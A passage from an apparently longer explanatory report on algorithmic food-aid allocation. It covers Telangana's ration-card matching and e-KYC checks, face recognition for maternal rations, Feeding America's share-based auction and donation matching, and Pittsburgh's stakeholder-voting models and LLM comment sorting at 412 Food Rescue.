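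Amnesty spent 2023 trying to test the software. It had no access to Samagra Vedika, so it planned to buy access to EntityMatch, the general Posidex product on which the system is based. It would then submit invented records to see which ones the program matched. The price was too high, and Amnesty never completed the audit. Even a successful test might have missed settings specific to Telangana.

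India's Right to Information Act lets officials withhold trade secrets but allows disclosure when a larger public interest justifies it. Amnesty found that the state had cited the company's rights without considering the public interest. Posidex did not answer Amnesty's letter and declined the journalists' request for an interview.

### New cards and another round of checks

The government that Telangana elected in late 2023 collected two million ration card applications and kept using the same technology to assess them. Activists asked it to change the process. They complained that the previous government had used "360-degree software" to reject thousands of applications without field inquiries or clear written reasons, South First reported.

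The new process does include local checks, at least on paper. Deccan Chronicle reported that officials were reviewing applications ward by ward and that the department had ordered detailed field surveys. By July 2025 the state had received more than 2.8 million applications that year and approved over 360,000 cards, according to *Telangana* (Murthy, 2025). Many of the remaining applications may still have been pending, so these figures don't give a rejection rate. The number of people covered rose from about 28 million in 2020 to 34 million in 2026, but this does not show whether families who had wrongly lost their cards got them back.

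Cardholders then had to pass an identity check called e-KYC (electronic "know your customer"), which compares their fingerprints or other biometrics with their Aadhaar record and the details on the card. Telangana set a deadline of 31 July 2026. Shortly before then, about 500,000 people had not completed the check, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Telangana Govt To Distribute 1.05cr Smart Ration Cards to Beneficiaries in Aug*. In Hyderabad, only 82% had completed it by October, according to Andhrajyothy's Telugu-language report *2 నెలలైనా 63శాతమే!* (2026). The newspaper blamed negligent recipients for the slow collection of the state's new smart cards. Some people may not have bothered, but failed fingerprint scans and long absences for work would produce the same numbers.

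### Identity checks across India

Indian states cancelled 24.9 million ration cards between 2020 and late 2025. The central government's reasons included duplicates, deaths, migration and e-KYC mismatches, according to Outlook India's *Government Deleted 2.49 Crore Ration Cards In Five Years* (2025). One person affected was Sakina Begum, who sells plastic cutlery in Mumbai and has three children and a disabled husband. She went to her ration shop three times before the server worked, and she completed her e-KYC in July 2025. She then received no more rations. The shopkeeper told her that her card had been cancelled, but didn't know why.

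The central government told parliament that it had received no complaints of wrongful cancellation. A year earlier, it had said in *Cancellation of Ration Cards Due to e-KYC* (Ministry of Consumer Affairs, Food & Public Distribution, 2024) that e-KYC was the states' responsibility and that it held no data on cards cancelled because of e-KYC. It had advised states to verify each case, including in the field. Families usually complain to a shop or a local office, so the lack of complaints to the central government is weak evidence that the cancellations were correct.

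The central government now also matches records itself, on a much larger scale. It compared ration lists with tax, vehicle and company records and flagged 85.1 million people for states to check, according to Free Press Journal's *States Eliminate 2.12 Crore Fake PDS Beneficiaries After Centre’s Data Audit*. By June 2026 states had removed about 22 million. The food minister, Pralhad Joshi, said this made room for nearly 30 million new cards, The Pioneer's *Centre may issue more ration cards after ineligible holders removed* reports.

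The best argument for removing people is that national law limits how many can get subsidized grain, so a car owner's card may keep out a poorer family. But the limit is still based on the 2011 census. Campaigners quoted by The Wire calculate that updating it would cover another 130 million people, many times the number removed.

The results also show why a flag alone should not stop someone's food. *Freebies To End For Many?* (Kharade, 2026) reports that Maharashtra checked flagged people door to door and had removed 7.5 million of the 17.8 million by February 2026, leaving more than half still on the list.

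### Face recognition for mothers and children

Since July 2025, pregnant women, nursing mothers and the families of young children have had to pass a face recognition check to collect take-home rations from village childcare centres. A worker photographs the recipient with a phone, and the Poshan Tracker app compares the picture with her Aadhaar photograph. *AI Facial Recognition Is Denying Food To Pregnant Women Across India* (Rizwan, 2026) describes an anaemic woman in Bihar, nine months pregnant, who had gone without rations for four months because she no longer looked like her Aadhaar photograph, which was taken before her marriage. She tried twice to update it, but the server was down both times. Another woman could not complete the earlier e-KYC step because the one-time password went to her husband's phone in Delhi.

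Rizwan's investigation found Google's ML Kit in the app and suggests that ML Kit determines who gets food. Google replied that ML Kit can't identify individuals. It only detects that a picture contains a face, so other software must compare faces. The government has not published that software's accuracy for pregnant women.

By the end of 2025, 27.9 million of 47.3 million eligible people had received rations through face recognition. Rizwan concludes that nearly half had been locked out, but the remaining share was 41%, and not all of those people had necessarily failed a scan. Some centres in Jharkhand had received no food for two months.

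The government's latest figures look much better. South First's *Poshan Tracker* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 97.87% of 43.7 million eligible people had passed both e-KYC and face matching, while 932,322 had not. The rate was 99.94% in Karnataka but only 75% in Arunachal Pradesh. Officials said that the app can match faces offline, that women can send someone else to collect their food, and that a person needs to be matched with Aadhaar only once. In February 2026 the government began accepting other identity documents from pregnant and nursing women, with a supervisor's approval.

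However, passing the match does not mean that someone received food, and removing people who fail also raises the percentage. Workers told Rizwan that supervisors had instructed them to remove people who failed and replace them with people who could pass. The number of eligible people fell by 3.6 million between December and June. Children growing too old for the programme could explain some of the fall, and the government has not said how many people were removed after failed scans.

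Two members of parliament asked how many people had received their food late or not at all because of the checks. The ministry answered with the 97.87% figure and a list of safeguards. Mansoor Ali Khan, one of the two members, said he would ask again in the next session.

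## Bidding for donated food among American food banks

The systems in Lebanon, Togo and Telangana determine who needs food without using any information about what people want. Feeding America, the largest hunger charity in the United States, once distributed donated food similarly, using a need formula and a queue. In 2005 it replaced the queue with an auction in which food banks bid in an invented currency. The auction needs no machine learning or optimizer, because the computer only has to find the highest bid.

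Feeding America oversees about 200 regional food banks that help around 49 million people a year, according to *Multi-Period Donation Allocation for Food Banks under Stochastic Capacity and Supply* (2026). Most of these food banks are warehouses that supply local food pantries and soup kitchens. When a manufacturer or retailer donates a truckload to Feeding America, the charity has to find a food bank to take it.

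### The queue

*How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (Prendergast, 2017) describes the old system, which dated from the late 1980s. Each food bank had a "Goal Factor", a measure of need based mainly on the number of poor people in its area. Feeding America compared this with the amount of food it had already offered each food bank, and offered the next load to the one furthest behind. That food bank had four to six hours to accept, and had to collect the load at its own expense. If it refused, Feeding America still counted the load as food received, a penalty meant to help clear donors' warehouses quickly, as donors wanted.

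The queue came close to allocating food in proportion to measured need, since a food bank with 1% more need got 1.01% more food. But it measured food only by weight, so a pound of potato chips counted as much as a pound of frozen chicken. It also ignored the roughly three-quarters of food banks' supplies that came from other donors, about which Feeding America knew little. The Idaho Food Bank was offered potatoes when it already had a warehouse full of them. A food bank could refuse fresh produce without penalty, but one with too much tinned fruit had to pay to fetch more or lose its place in the queue.

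### How the auction works

Under the new rules, called the Choice System, Feeding America gives each food bank a budget of "shares" in proportion to its Goal Factor. Shares can buy only what is on the system. Food banks submit sealed bids, bidding closes twice each weekday, and the highest bidder gets the truckload and pays what it bid. Bids can go as low as −2,000 shares, so a food bank can earn shares by taking a load nobody wants. At midnight, Feeding America returns the shares spent that day to all the food banks, again in proportion to need.

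Suppose there are only three food banks, with 10,000 shares between them, and two loads, one of cereal and one of soft drinks.

| | Food bank A | Food bank B | Food bank C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of total need | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Opening balance | 5,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| Bid for cereal | 2,400 | 1,800 | 2,000 |
| Bid for soft drinks | none | −300 | −500 |
| Balance after the auction | 2,600 | 3,300 | 2,000 |
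| Shares returned at midnight | 1,050 | 630 | 420 |
| Closing balance | 3,650 | 3,930 | 2,420 |

A wins the cereal and pays 2,400 shares. B asks for fewer shares than C to take the soft drinks, so B gets them along with 300 shares. That leaves 2,100 shares to hand back to the food banks. C wins nothing but starts the next day with 420 more shares, while A has 1,350 fewer. In this tiny network, A gets back half of what it spends, so high bids use up fewer of its shares. In a network of 200 food banks, an average one gets back about 0.5% of what it spends.

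Marketplace's *How Feeding America's "Choice System" facilitates equitable food distribution* (2025) follows Daryle Bascom, who bids for a food bank in Missouri. During a government shutdown that had disrupted the usual supply of baby formula, he won a truckload of snacks for 3,000 shares but lost the formula he really wanted. A food bank in New York won it for 40,000 shares, more than Bascom's food bank had in total.

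### Objections from the food banks

The committee that designed the system had eight food bank directors, three Feeding America staff and four academics, including Prendergast. Many directors distrusted markets. John Arnold of the Western Michigan food bank told Prendergast, "I am a socialist. That's why I run a food bank." But Arnold was willing to listen, and he later became one of the system's keenest users.

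Selling the food for dollars would also have shown how much each food bank wanted it, but the best fundraisers, often in richer areas, would have won the food. An invented currency avoided that problem. The directors' remaining worries were mostly about details that might favour large food banks, and the committee wrote a rule to address each worry.

| Worry | Rule | Use up to 2011, unless stated |
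|---|---|---|
| Large food banks could assign staff to outbid others at the last minute | Sealed bids, with every load listed at least two hours ahead | All auctions |
| A small food bank can't use a whole truckload | Joint bids | 1.2–2% of winning bids |
| The best loads could cost more than a small food bank's balance | Interest-free credit for food banks with below-median need scores | About 11% of winning bids from 2008 |
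| Some directors had never bid online | A three-month trial, and the option of having Feeding America bid for them | Delegation only during absences |
| The need formula could miss local hardship | Appeals to a committee of food bank directors | No appeals reported by 2017 |

With credit, C in the example could have borrowed enough to outbid A for the cereal, then repaid the loan with at least half of its new shares each night. Credit helps less in a sudden shortage, because it covers only the estimated cost of a desirable load.

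The directors also feared that "food-rich" food banks, which have many local donors, would take all the best loads. Prendergast (2015), in a draft of *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks*, recalls that one director was delighted to realize that if Los Angeles spent a huge number of shares on frozen chicken, the other food banks would get those shares that night. The committee considered giving food-rich areas smaller budgets but could not agree on how to identify them, since some food banks close to big distributors still got little food. Instead it put a 10% tax on food that food banks resold through the system, reasoning that any food bank selling food probably had enough. Feeding America's members then easily approved the whole proposal in a vote.

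### What food banks bought

The bids revealed differences that the queue had hidden. Between 2005 and 2011, a pound of cereal cost as many shares as 49 pounds of fresh produce. Food-rich food banks saved their shares for cereal, pasta and other expensive loads, or didn't spend them at all. That kept prices down for food-poor food banks, which bought large amounts of cheaper food. They received 66% more of the cheaper foods and 10% more of the expensive ones than they had under the queue.

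A 2016 version of Prendergast's *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* estimates that the smallest 20% of food banks received half of the gains from replacing the queue with an auction. A food bank with 10% more measured need received 10% more pounds of food under the queue, but only 4.3% more under the auction. Large food banks had more food from other sources and chose quality over quantity, so this drop does not necessarily mean a retreat from allocating by need.

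Prendergast (2022), in the published version of *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks*, finds that small food banks got 72% more pounds per client than large ones, with little loss of nutrition. He estimates that the reallocation made the food worth 21% more, or $115 million a year, and that collecting it from closer donors saved another $16 million.

Donations also rose by more than 100 million pounds a year. The timing suggests that the auction helped, since the system handled 192 million pounds in its first seven months, compared with about 140 million in the same part of a normal year. Food banks reselling their own surplus supplied 12 million pounds of that. Prendergast acknowledges that the rest is harder to attribute. The total food Feeding America handled, including food it bought, doubled over the following decade.

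Prendergast was evaluating a system he had helped design, so a separate estimate is useful. Altmann's *Choice by Design* analysed bids from 2014 to 2017 and simulated how the same food would have been allocated under the queue. Compared with the queue, the auction was worth as much to food banks as a 32.7% increase in the food supply, and 87.9% of them were better off. The rest tended to be smaller than average and had done well under the queue by accepting almost anything that other food banks refused. None of their individual losses was statistically significant.

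Altmann attributes 48% of the improvement to offering many loads at once, which let managers compare them, and 36% to letting food banks show how strongly they wanted each load. Other food charities might therefore gain a good deal just by listing the day's donations together, although Altmann could not simulate such a listing without an auction.

### Whose preferences a bid expresses

Both estimates measure value by food banks' bids, which managers decide. A manager's bid for yogurt depends on fridge space and the cost of sending a truck as well as on what clients like. Altmann finds that changes in stocks account for about 93% of the variation in bidding that the rest of the model can't explain. The high price of cereal relative to produce likewise shows that food banks already had plenty of produce, and gives little evidence of how much their clients enjoyed it.

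Recipients have some indirect influence. If they leave lentils on the pantry shelf, the food bank's stock stays high and its manager will probably stop bidding for lentils. But the same thing happens if people want lentils and can't get to the pantry. Managers also have their own aims. Some focus on nutrition, while others try to get as much food of any kind as they can.

A bid also combines the needs of a whole population into a single number. Suppose a food bank serves 950 families who would each get a little use from a load of snacks and 50 who badly need baby formula. Its manager must decide how many shares to offer for each load, which means weighing the needs of the 50 families against those of the 950 without recording how much weight each group received.

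Aggarwal, Mertzanidis and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design with Delegated Bidding*, prove that bidding can leave the worst-off person with an arbitrarily small fraction of what the fairest allocation would guarantee everyone, even if every manager bids faithfully for the people they serve. This can happen when the highest bidder takes the whole load, and changing how the shares are divided among food banks doesn't remove the problem.

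They propose splitting each load in proportion to the bids and charging every bidder what it bid. If New York had bid 40,000 shares for the formula and Missouri 10,000, Missouri would have received a fifth of it. Splitting always achieves at least half of the highest possible geometric mean of everyone's benefits, a measure that ranks allocations the same way as the logarithm rule in the canal example.

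Aggarwal and colleagues call this a minor tweak, but their model assumes loads can be divided freely. In practice, a fifth of a truckload is about 5,000 to 6,000 pounds, and somebody would have to pay to take it from the donor to Missouri. The proof concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show how often the current auction fails people. Still, splitting could help in the formula auction, since a little formula in many places may do more good than a truckload in one.

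Only food banks use the invented currency. They often charge pantries and soup kitchens real money for food, so a pantry with few donors can face the disadvantage that Feeding America wanted to spare food banks. Prendergast has suggested giving pantries an invented currency too.

### Correcting the estimate of need

A food bank's budget is only as good as its Goal Factor. The formula adopted with the auction is

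need = 0.73 × *P* + 0.22 × *M* + 0.05 × *H*

where *P* is the number of people in the area below the federal poverty line, *M* the number between the line and 185% of it, and *H* the number above that. Feeding America divides the result by the same sum for the whole country. The coefficients reflect how much each group uses pantries and soup kitchens, so they may understate the needs of people who can't reach one.

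An area with 100,000 people in each of the two poorer groups and 300,000 in the third has a need of 110,000. If a factory closes and 10,000 people fall from the middle group into poverty, its measured need should rise to 115,100. Until somebody updates the data, the food bank gets 4.4% fewer shares than it should, and the error recurs every night when Feeding America redistributes the spent shares.

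The appeals committee could raise a food bank's Goal Factor by up to 50% for up to three years. Prendergast takes the lack of appeals as a sign that small food banks were content. This is more persuasive than a lack of complaints from aid recipients would be, because food bank directors know the rules and have colleagues on the committee. But a director may not notice a 4% shortfall. Altmann later found a few food banks whose spending did not fit their calculated Goal Factors. The largest mismatch was for a food bank in an area with little access to shops selling fresh food. Altmann thinks these food banks may have asked the committee for a higher Goal Factor, though the mismatches could also come from reconstructing the scores with public data.

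Errors that give a food bank too many shares are less likely to reach the committee, since the food bank has no reason to appeal. The auction limits the harm somewhat, because Feeding America stops giving shares to any food bank that has saved 200,000, and unspent shares leave prices lower for the others.

Feeding America also requires food banks to document that they distribute food almost equitably. *Multi-Period Donation Allocation for Food Banks under Stochastic Capacity and Supply* models perfect equity as each county getting food in proportion to its share of the food bank's food-insecure population, so a county with 10% of that population gets 10% of the food. Such documentation could reveal that a food bank neglects a county, but not that the population estimate is wrong. If a county's estimated share is 10% and its true share is 12%, a food bank that sends it 10% of the food will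 still appear perfectly equitable.

### Matching food that can't wait

The auction was too slow for fresh produce, and Feeding America removed produce from it in about 2015. Feeding America has a separate online platform, MealConnect, for unexpected donations such as a shop's unsold food. Stanford's *Researchers tap data science to aid volunteering nonprofits*, published in May 2026, describes how Daniela Saban of Stanford and two Yale researchers, Vahideh Manshadi and Soonbong Lee, tried to improve MealConnect's matching tool, Real-Time.

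Real-Time gave a food bank a ranked list of nearby pantries, churches and other agencies that it could email to offer a donation. The ranking favoured agencies that were close and responsive. Each had 90 minutes to answer, and the offers stopped after four rejections. Nearly a quarter of these donations went to waste. Small agencies often missed out because they had nobody there to check for offers or no way to collect the food.

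Feeding America wanted to save as much food as possible and share it fairly. The researchers interviewed people there and at food banks, then turned those goals into an objective function that balances the chance of placing a donation against giving agencies food in proportion to their needs. Their algorithm uses dynamic programming to plan a series of offers, accounting for what each offer would leave for later. It offers a donation to several agencies at once, gives them 45 minutes to respond, and uses a ranking to choose between them if more than one accepts. It also penalizes some allocations in advance, because nobody knows what food will arrive next.

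An invented example shows why a food bank can share donations more fairly without losing much food. Suppose a large agency accepts 60% of offers and a small one 20%, independently. If the large agency gets the first offer, it receives 60% of donations, the small one receives 8%, and 32% is left over. If both get the offer at the same time and the small agency has priority, it receives 20% and the large one 48%. The same 32% is left over, but the food bank learns this after one round and has more time to try other agencies.

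In a simulator, the new algorithm substantially reduced waste and shared food more equitably. Stanford's summary credits Feeding America's updated system with these improvements, but the article reports only simulated results, and Feeding America adopted only some of the recommendations, including a shorter time between offers. If Feeding America shortened the deadline without also sending offers to several agencies at once, a church pantry whose only volunteer checks email at lunchtime could miss more offers.

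Agencies using Real-Time can accept or decline a donation, but they can't say how much they want it. The redesigned algorithm also gives each agency a fixed level of need based on its service area, so a pantry's priority would not rise if a local factory closed and the queue outside doubled.

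## Stakeholder voting on food rescue in Pittsburgh

In Pittsburgh, researchers let pantry workers, volunteer drivers, food donors and staff at the charity 412 Food Rescue decide how a ranking of recipients should balance need against speed. Pantries on Feeding America's matching platform had no such say, though they could accept or decline a donation. 412 Food Rescue collects surplus food from shops and caterers and takes it straight to organizations that serve people in need. The researchers modeled each participant's views, used each model to rank these organizations, and used a voting rule to combine the rankings. They tested the system on past donations. 412 Food Rescue later adopted a simpler tool, and neither the researchers nor the tool's maker has reported using the votes to place a real donation.

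### One recipient for each donation

When a shop has food to give away, a dispatcher at 412 Food Rescue chooses one organization to receive it and posts the trip on an app, where a volunteer can claim it. Choosing the nearest organization keeps the drive short, but donors are often in wealthier areas, so always choosing it would send more food to neighbourhoods that need it less. Poorer neighbourhoods may be further away, which can make it harder for staff to find a driver.

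*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) found that dispatchers had no agreed way to balance efficiency and fairness. On a busy day each had more than 100 donations to place, and they tended to choose organizations they had used recently. As a result, 20% of the organizations received 70% of the donations. *Efficiency and Fairness of Food Rescue Platforms* (Yuan, Lo and colleagues, 2019) reports that between January and late August 2018 one organization received 420 donations, almost two a day, while at least one other received none.

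### A model of each participant

Lee and colleagues first needed a list of factors that a model could take into account. They started from earlier interviews with people involved in the charity and kept the eight factors that came up most often and had reliable data:

- travel time from the donor
- the number of people the organization serves
- access to fresh food in its clients' neighbourhood
- median household income there
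- the poverty rate there
- weeks since the organization's last donation
- its total donations over the past three months
- whether the food is common, such as bread, or less common, such as meat

They left out addresses and types of organization, which might have hinted at clients' race, age or gender and prompted biased answers.

In the first session, each participant answered 40 to 50 questions on a website. Each question described two invented organizations and asked which should get the donation. A program then fitted a formula to the answers:

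score = *β*₁*x*₁ + *β*₂*x*₂ + …

Each *x* is a factor, such as travel time, and each *β* is the weight the participant seems to give it. People don't answer with perfect consistency, so the method assumes some random error in each of the two scores they compare. It finds the weights that make their answers most likely. The researchers also tried more complicated models, including neural networks, but these predicted the answers less well.

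In the second session, participants wrote their own scoring rules, giving points to each factor. Thirteen then answered another 50 to 100 questions to retrain their learned models. In the third session, the researchers showed participants both models without saying which was which, and went through the cases where the models disagreed. Ten people chose the learned model and five chose their own rules.

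On 50 new questions, the learned models predicted an average of 83% of a participant's answers, and the written rules predicted 78%. Random guessing would get 50%, and one volunteer's learned model predicted only 56%. The director of a shelter and food pantry chose his written rules even though they matched 76% of his answers and the learned model matched 90%. He thought a policy should come from principles rather than case-by-case choices.

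The method used to ask people for their preferences could also change what they seemed to want. One member of 412 Food Rescue's staff wrote rules that favoured poor neighbourhoods, but when she compared pairs of organizations, she thought about daily operations and gave more weight to travel time. She chose the model learned from her comparisons because she found it more realistic than her written rules.

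Eight participants dropped out before the third session. The researchers still used the models learned from those participants, so more than a third of the models in the final system belonged to people who had never reviewed them.

### Counting the votes

For each donation, every participant's model ranks the eligible organizations, and the Borda rule combines the rankings. With *m* organizations, each model's first choice gets *m* − 1 points, its second gets *m* − 2, and so on down to zero for its last. The organization with the most points wins.

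In a simplified example with three voters and three organizations, each voter's model starts with the poverty rate and subtracts points for every minute of driving. The staff member's model subtracts 2 points a minute, the pantry worker's 0.5 and the volunteer's 1.2.

| Organization | Staff member | Pantry worker | Volunteer | Total with equal votes | Total with weighted votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
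| A: 10 minutes away, 15% poverty | Score −5, 2 points | Score 10, 0 points | Score 3, 1 point | 3 | 111 |
| B: 20 minutes away, 30% poverty | Score −10, 1 point | Score 20, 1 point | Score 6, 2 points | 4 | 108 |
| C: 40 minutes away, 45% poverty | Score −35, 0 points | Score 25, 2 points | Score −3, 0 points | 2 | 48 |

With equal votes, B wins because nobody ranks it last. The final column multiplies the staff member's points by 46, the pantry worker's by 24 and the volunteer's by 19, the weights the Pittsburgh project gave those groups. With these weights, A wins, although everyone's rankings are the same.

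The rule uses only the order of the scores. The staff member's model scores B 25 points above C, and the pantry worker's scores C 5 points above B, but each lead counts as one place. In Feeding America's auction, by contrast, a food bank can bid more for the loads it wants most.

Lee and colleagues chose the Borda rule partly because it tolerates mistakes in the learned models. Procaccia (2026), one of the researchers, explains in a lecture that if two organizations' true totals are far enough apart, prediction errors are unlikely to reverse their order. Errors can more easily change a close result. If the program learned that the volunteer subtracts 0.9 points a minute instead of 1.2, the volunteer's ranking would become B, C, A, and B would beat A by 108 to 92. The dispatcher could still catch such an error, because the system was designed to show the top twelve organizations, with each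 group's average ranking, and leave the final choice to a person.

### Who voted, and how much each vote counted

The 23 models represented three members of 412 Food Rescue's staff, eight employees of recipient organizations (one of them an animal shelter), six volunteers and six donors. One of the volunteer models represented a couple who took part together. Apart from the staff, participants had answered an email from the charity, and the researchers paid them $10 an hour. All but one were white, and the average household income among those who reported it was $65,700.

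The participants decided how much each group's vote should count. All but one thought voting power should depend on people's roles, and the researchers averaged their answers.

| Group | Share of the vote | Number of models | Share per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 412 Food Rescue staff | 46% | 3 | 15.3% |
| Recipient organizations | 24% | 8 | 3.0% |
| Volunteers | 19% | 6 | 3.2% |
| Donors | 11% | 6 | 1.8% |

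A staff member's model therefore counted about five times as much as a pantry worker's. Thirteen of 15 participants gave the staff the largest share because staff ran the operation and knew the most about it. This is a reasonable argument, and pantry workers helped make the decision. But the staff's own answers also counted toward the average, and the researchers had already decided which groups could receive a share.

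The clients who eat the food did not take part as a group, so employees of the recipient organizations spoke for them. Lee and colleagues explain that clients generally don't know where a pantry's food comes from, so they lack the experience to judge effects on drivers and donors. The charity also had no contact details for clients, for privacy reasons.

The lack of contact details was an obstacle, though pantries could have put up a notice. The argument about experience is weaker. Participants gave donors the smallest share because donors have no role once the food leaves their premises, yet donors still got 11% of the vote. Clients would know things that donors don't, such as whether a pantry has run out of food by the time they finish work. Lee and colleagues planned to include clients in the next version.

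Other teams have made the same omission. For *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), Delgado, Madaio and colleagues interviewed a researcher whose team had also trained models to make allocation decisions for stakeholders. The team had started with the people it could easily contact, and the researcher regretted leaving out those the project was meant to benefit.

### Replaying five months of donations

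Lee and colleagues ran the finished system on 1,760 donations that dispatchers had placed between March and August 2018, with 380 organizations eligible to receive them.

| Measure | Dispatchers | Voting system |
|---|---|---|
| Median donations per organization | 2 | 4 |
| Most donations to one organization | 59 | 20 |
| Share of donations going to the less-served half of organizations | about 5% | about 20% |
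| Gini index (0 is perfectly equal, 100 gives everything to one organization) | 68 | 42 |
| Median poverty rate in the clients' neighbourhood | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The voting system spread donations more evenly, sent more of them to poor neighbourhoods, and shortened the typical trip. The dispatchers had evidently been doing worse than necessary on both equity and distance, so the system could improve one without worsening the other.

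The replay probably overstates the system's performance somewhat. It excluded organizations that were closed or didn't take that type of food, but otherwise assumed that the chosen organization would accept the donation, whereas real dispatchers had to find one that answered the phone.

Voting may not have been necessary to spread donations evenly. Choosing at random among the eligible organizations produced a more equal spread than the voting-based system, with a Gini index of 32. Yuan and colleagues tested a rule that gives each donation to the organization that has filled the least of its quota, and resets the quotas once all are full. In their simulation on 2018 data, one version of the rule gave every organization between 25 and 33 donations. The votes mattered more for balancing poverty against distance, which neither of these methods does. An analyst could have written a formula with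 a similar balance, but the participants would have had no part in choosing it.

### Suggested Nonprofits

Dispatchers now have a tool called Suggested Nonprofits. Food Rescue Hero, the software platform that 412 Food Rescue and similar charities use, introduced it some time after October 2023. Min Kyung Lee, who led the WeBuildAI study, and another researcher helped identify the data the tool might need.

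The tool first removes organizations that are closed or can't accept the type of food on offer. It then ranks the rest, moving an organization up if it is close to the donor or hasn't received food for a while. Dispatchers choose from the list. Food Rescue Hero's description doesn't specify how many extra miles would offset a week's wait. The Pittsburgh participants spent several sessions working out that trade-off.

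The developers considered adding local rates of food insecurity, but left them out because some areas had no consistent data. They thought using the rates would make the tool work less well for some charities than for others. As a result, if two pantries are three miles from a donor and both last received food a month ago, the tool does not favour the one in the poorer neighbourhood. The 2019 models avoided this by using census poverty rates and a federal map of food access, both of which cover the whole United States. These measure hunger less precisely, but they would have let the ranking take some account of need.

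Missing records can also affect who gets food. If an organization's profile doesn't list its storage capacity, each charity decides whether the tool should still suggest that organization. Leaving such organizations out avoids sending frozen meat to a pantry without a freezer, but may also exclude a small pantry whose only volunteer never filled in the form.

The voting system appears never to have been put into use. Food Rescue Hero doesn't mention the votes, the group weights or the participants' models. In 2019 Lee and colleagues described field use as the next step, but Procaccia still presented only the replay in his spring 2026 lecture. Researchers have published deployment studies of other tools at the charity, such as *A Deployment Study of a Data-Driven Volunteer Engagement System for Food Security*, so they would probably have reported on the voting system too if it were in use.

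Suggested Nonprofits ranks by distance and time since the last donation, the two factors that 412 Food Rescue's staff weighted most heavily in 2019. Pantry workers, drivers and donors had given most factors roughly equal weight, including income, poverty and access to food. The gaps in the data are enough to explain the difference, and nothing suggests that anyone copied the staff's models. Still, the result is closer to what the staff wanted than to what the other groups wanted.

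Hannah Ridge, Food Rescue Hero's director of partner success, reports that deliveries to sites in the lowest quarter have doubled since the tool's launch. This is encouraging, but she doesn't give the starting numbers, so the increase could be as small as from one delivery to two. Some sites that had unusually few deliveries in one period would also have received more in the next without the tool.

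Ridge argues against letting organizations claim donations themselves from an online board, because that favours those with staff to watch it. Evidence from Benadè and Alptekinoglu (2023) supports her. In *Achieving Rawlsian Justice in Food Rescue*, they studied a platform that gives each donation to the first organization to claim it. In several Florida counties, 5% of recipients got half the donations. They propose telling slower organizations about a donation before faster ones. In their simulations, this cut the share of donations going to the best-served 20% of recipients from about 75% to 30%, though it took longer to place the food. Recipients would still decide what to take, and they wouldn't have to train a model.

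### Learned models in place of voters

The practical argument for learned models is that people can't vote on every donation. The researcher who regretted leaving people out told Delgado and colleagues that nobody could vote 100 times a day with about a minute for each decision.

Building the models also showed 412 Food Rescue's staff that some of them favoured medium-sized organizations and others large ones. The volunteers' models varied widely, though staff had assumed that volunteers cared mostly about short drives, and one staff member wondered whether she had been hearing mainly from people who complained. Participants said they found the algorithm fair. Many came to think better of the charity, but one driver trusted it less after seeing how little weight its staff gave to the factors she cared about. The participants had volunteered hours of their time, so others might be harder to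 convince.

Participants might also try to manipulate the result. In the weighted example, A wins, although the pantry worker likes it least. If she had answered the questions as though each minute of driving subtracted 0.9 points instead of 0.5, her model would have ranked B first, and B would have beaten A by 132 to 111. But the same model would also vote on later donations, including some that C could have won. Lee and colleagues therefore consider it virtually impossible to benefit from such tactics, but acknowledge that this needs testing in practice.

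A simpler tactic, which requires no foresight, is to favour a factor that benefits one's own organisation. One pantry in the study served a neighbourhood with a 53% poverty rate, so a heavy weight on poverty would help it with almost every donation. An employee there could sincerely believe that poverty should count that much, and nobody could tell from the model whether the employee was sincere or self-interested.

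Voting can also leave a minority with less influence than its numbers suggest. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, analyse a different method, which averages everyone's weights into one formula. In their model, there are two groups, and the members of each share the same weights. Their formula implies that a 30% minority will win about 26% of disputes if it disagrees with the majority on half of all pairs, but only about 13% if it disagrees on five pairs in six. If both groups misreport their weights to get their way and the result is stable, the majority wins every dispute. These figures don't apply directly to the Borda rule, but Feffer and colleagues note that Borda doesn't necessarily prevent strategic voting either.

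A more basic objection is that people can choose only from the options they are given. Robertson and Salehi (2020), in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, studied San Francisco's school assignment system, which matched children to schools using their families' ranked lists. Families could rank existing schools but could not use the lists to ask for a better one nearby. The system made segregation worse, and in 2018 the district voted to redesign it. Similarly, a pantry worker in Pittsburgh could say how much weight poverty should get relative to travel time but could not use the model to request a refrigerator.

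Robertson and Salehi accept that combining preferences can build trust when people have roughly equal power. They suggest letting people vote on a system's rules as well as its results, and cite work by Lee and colleagues as an example. The Pittsburgh project did better than most by that standard. Delgado and colleagues reviewed 80 papers on participatory AI and found only eight in which stakeholders could influence the type of model, its factors, its objective or its decision thresholds. The researchers in Pittsburgh still picked the voting rule. They asked participants about it, but three said they had trouble thinking of an alternative.

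Delgado and colleagues also warn that a learned model captures someone's values at a single moment. If a volunteer trained a model in 2018, then lost their job and began relying on a pantry, the model would keep voting as before until somebody retrained it.

Newer proposals extend the idea but don't solve this problem. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) treats stakeholders as voters and would use machine learning to infer their judgements from a set of comparisons or a written description of what they want. *Beyond Predictions* (2025) uses a trained model to represent each stakeholder, but leaves open how to find out what that person wants. In Pittsburgh, finding this out took several sessions with each participant, in a year-long research project that produced 23 models.

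### Sorting volunteers' comments

412 Food Rescue now uses a large language model to sort comments from one group of stakeholders, its volunteers. They can leave a rating and a comment after each trip, and the charity receives more than 1,800 comments a year. *RescueLens* (Raman, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool, which sorts the comments into seven categories, such as too little food, a problem with the recipient or wrong directions. The tool officially launched in May 2025 and costs about $15 a year to run.

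RescueLens also suggests new directions for drivers and ranks donors and recipients each month by how often trips go wrong. Five donors, about 0.5% of the total, accounted for at least a quarter of the complaints in each of four categories, so staff know whom to call first. The charity's donor relations coordinator said that about half the comments RescueLens reports lead to something staff can act on.

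According to the paper's abstract, the tool finds 96% of the comments that describe a problem, and 71% of the comments it flags describe real problems. The detailed results, from a test on 125 comments, put these figures at 97% and 83%. The tool is much less reliable at identifying problems with recipients, as only 48% of the comments it gave that label belonged in the category. Staff can correct a label when they read the comment, but the monthly ranking uses the tool's labels, so a pantry could move up the list because of a complaint about something else.

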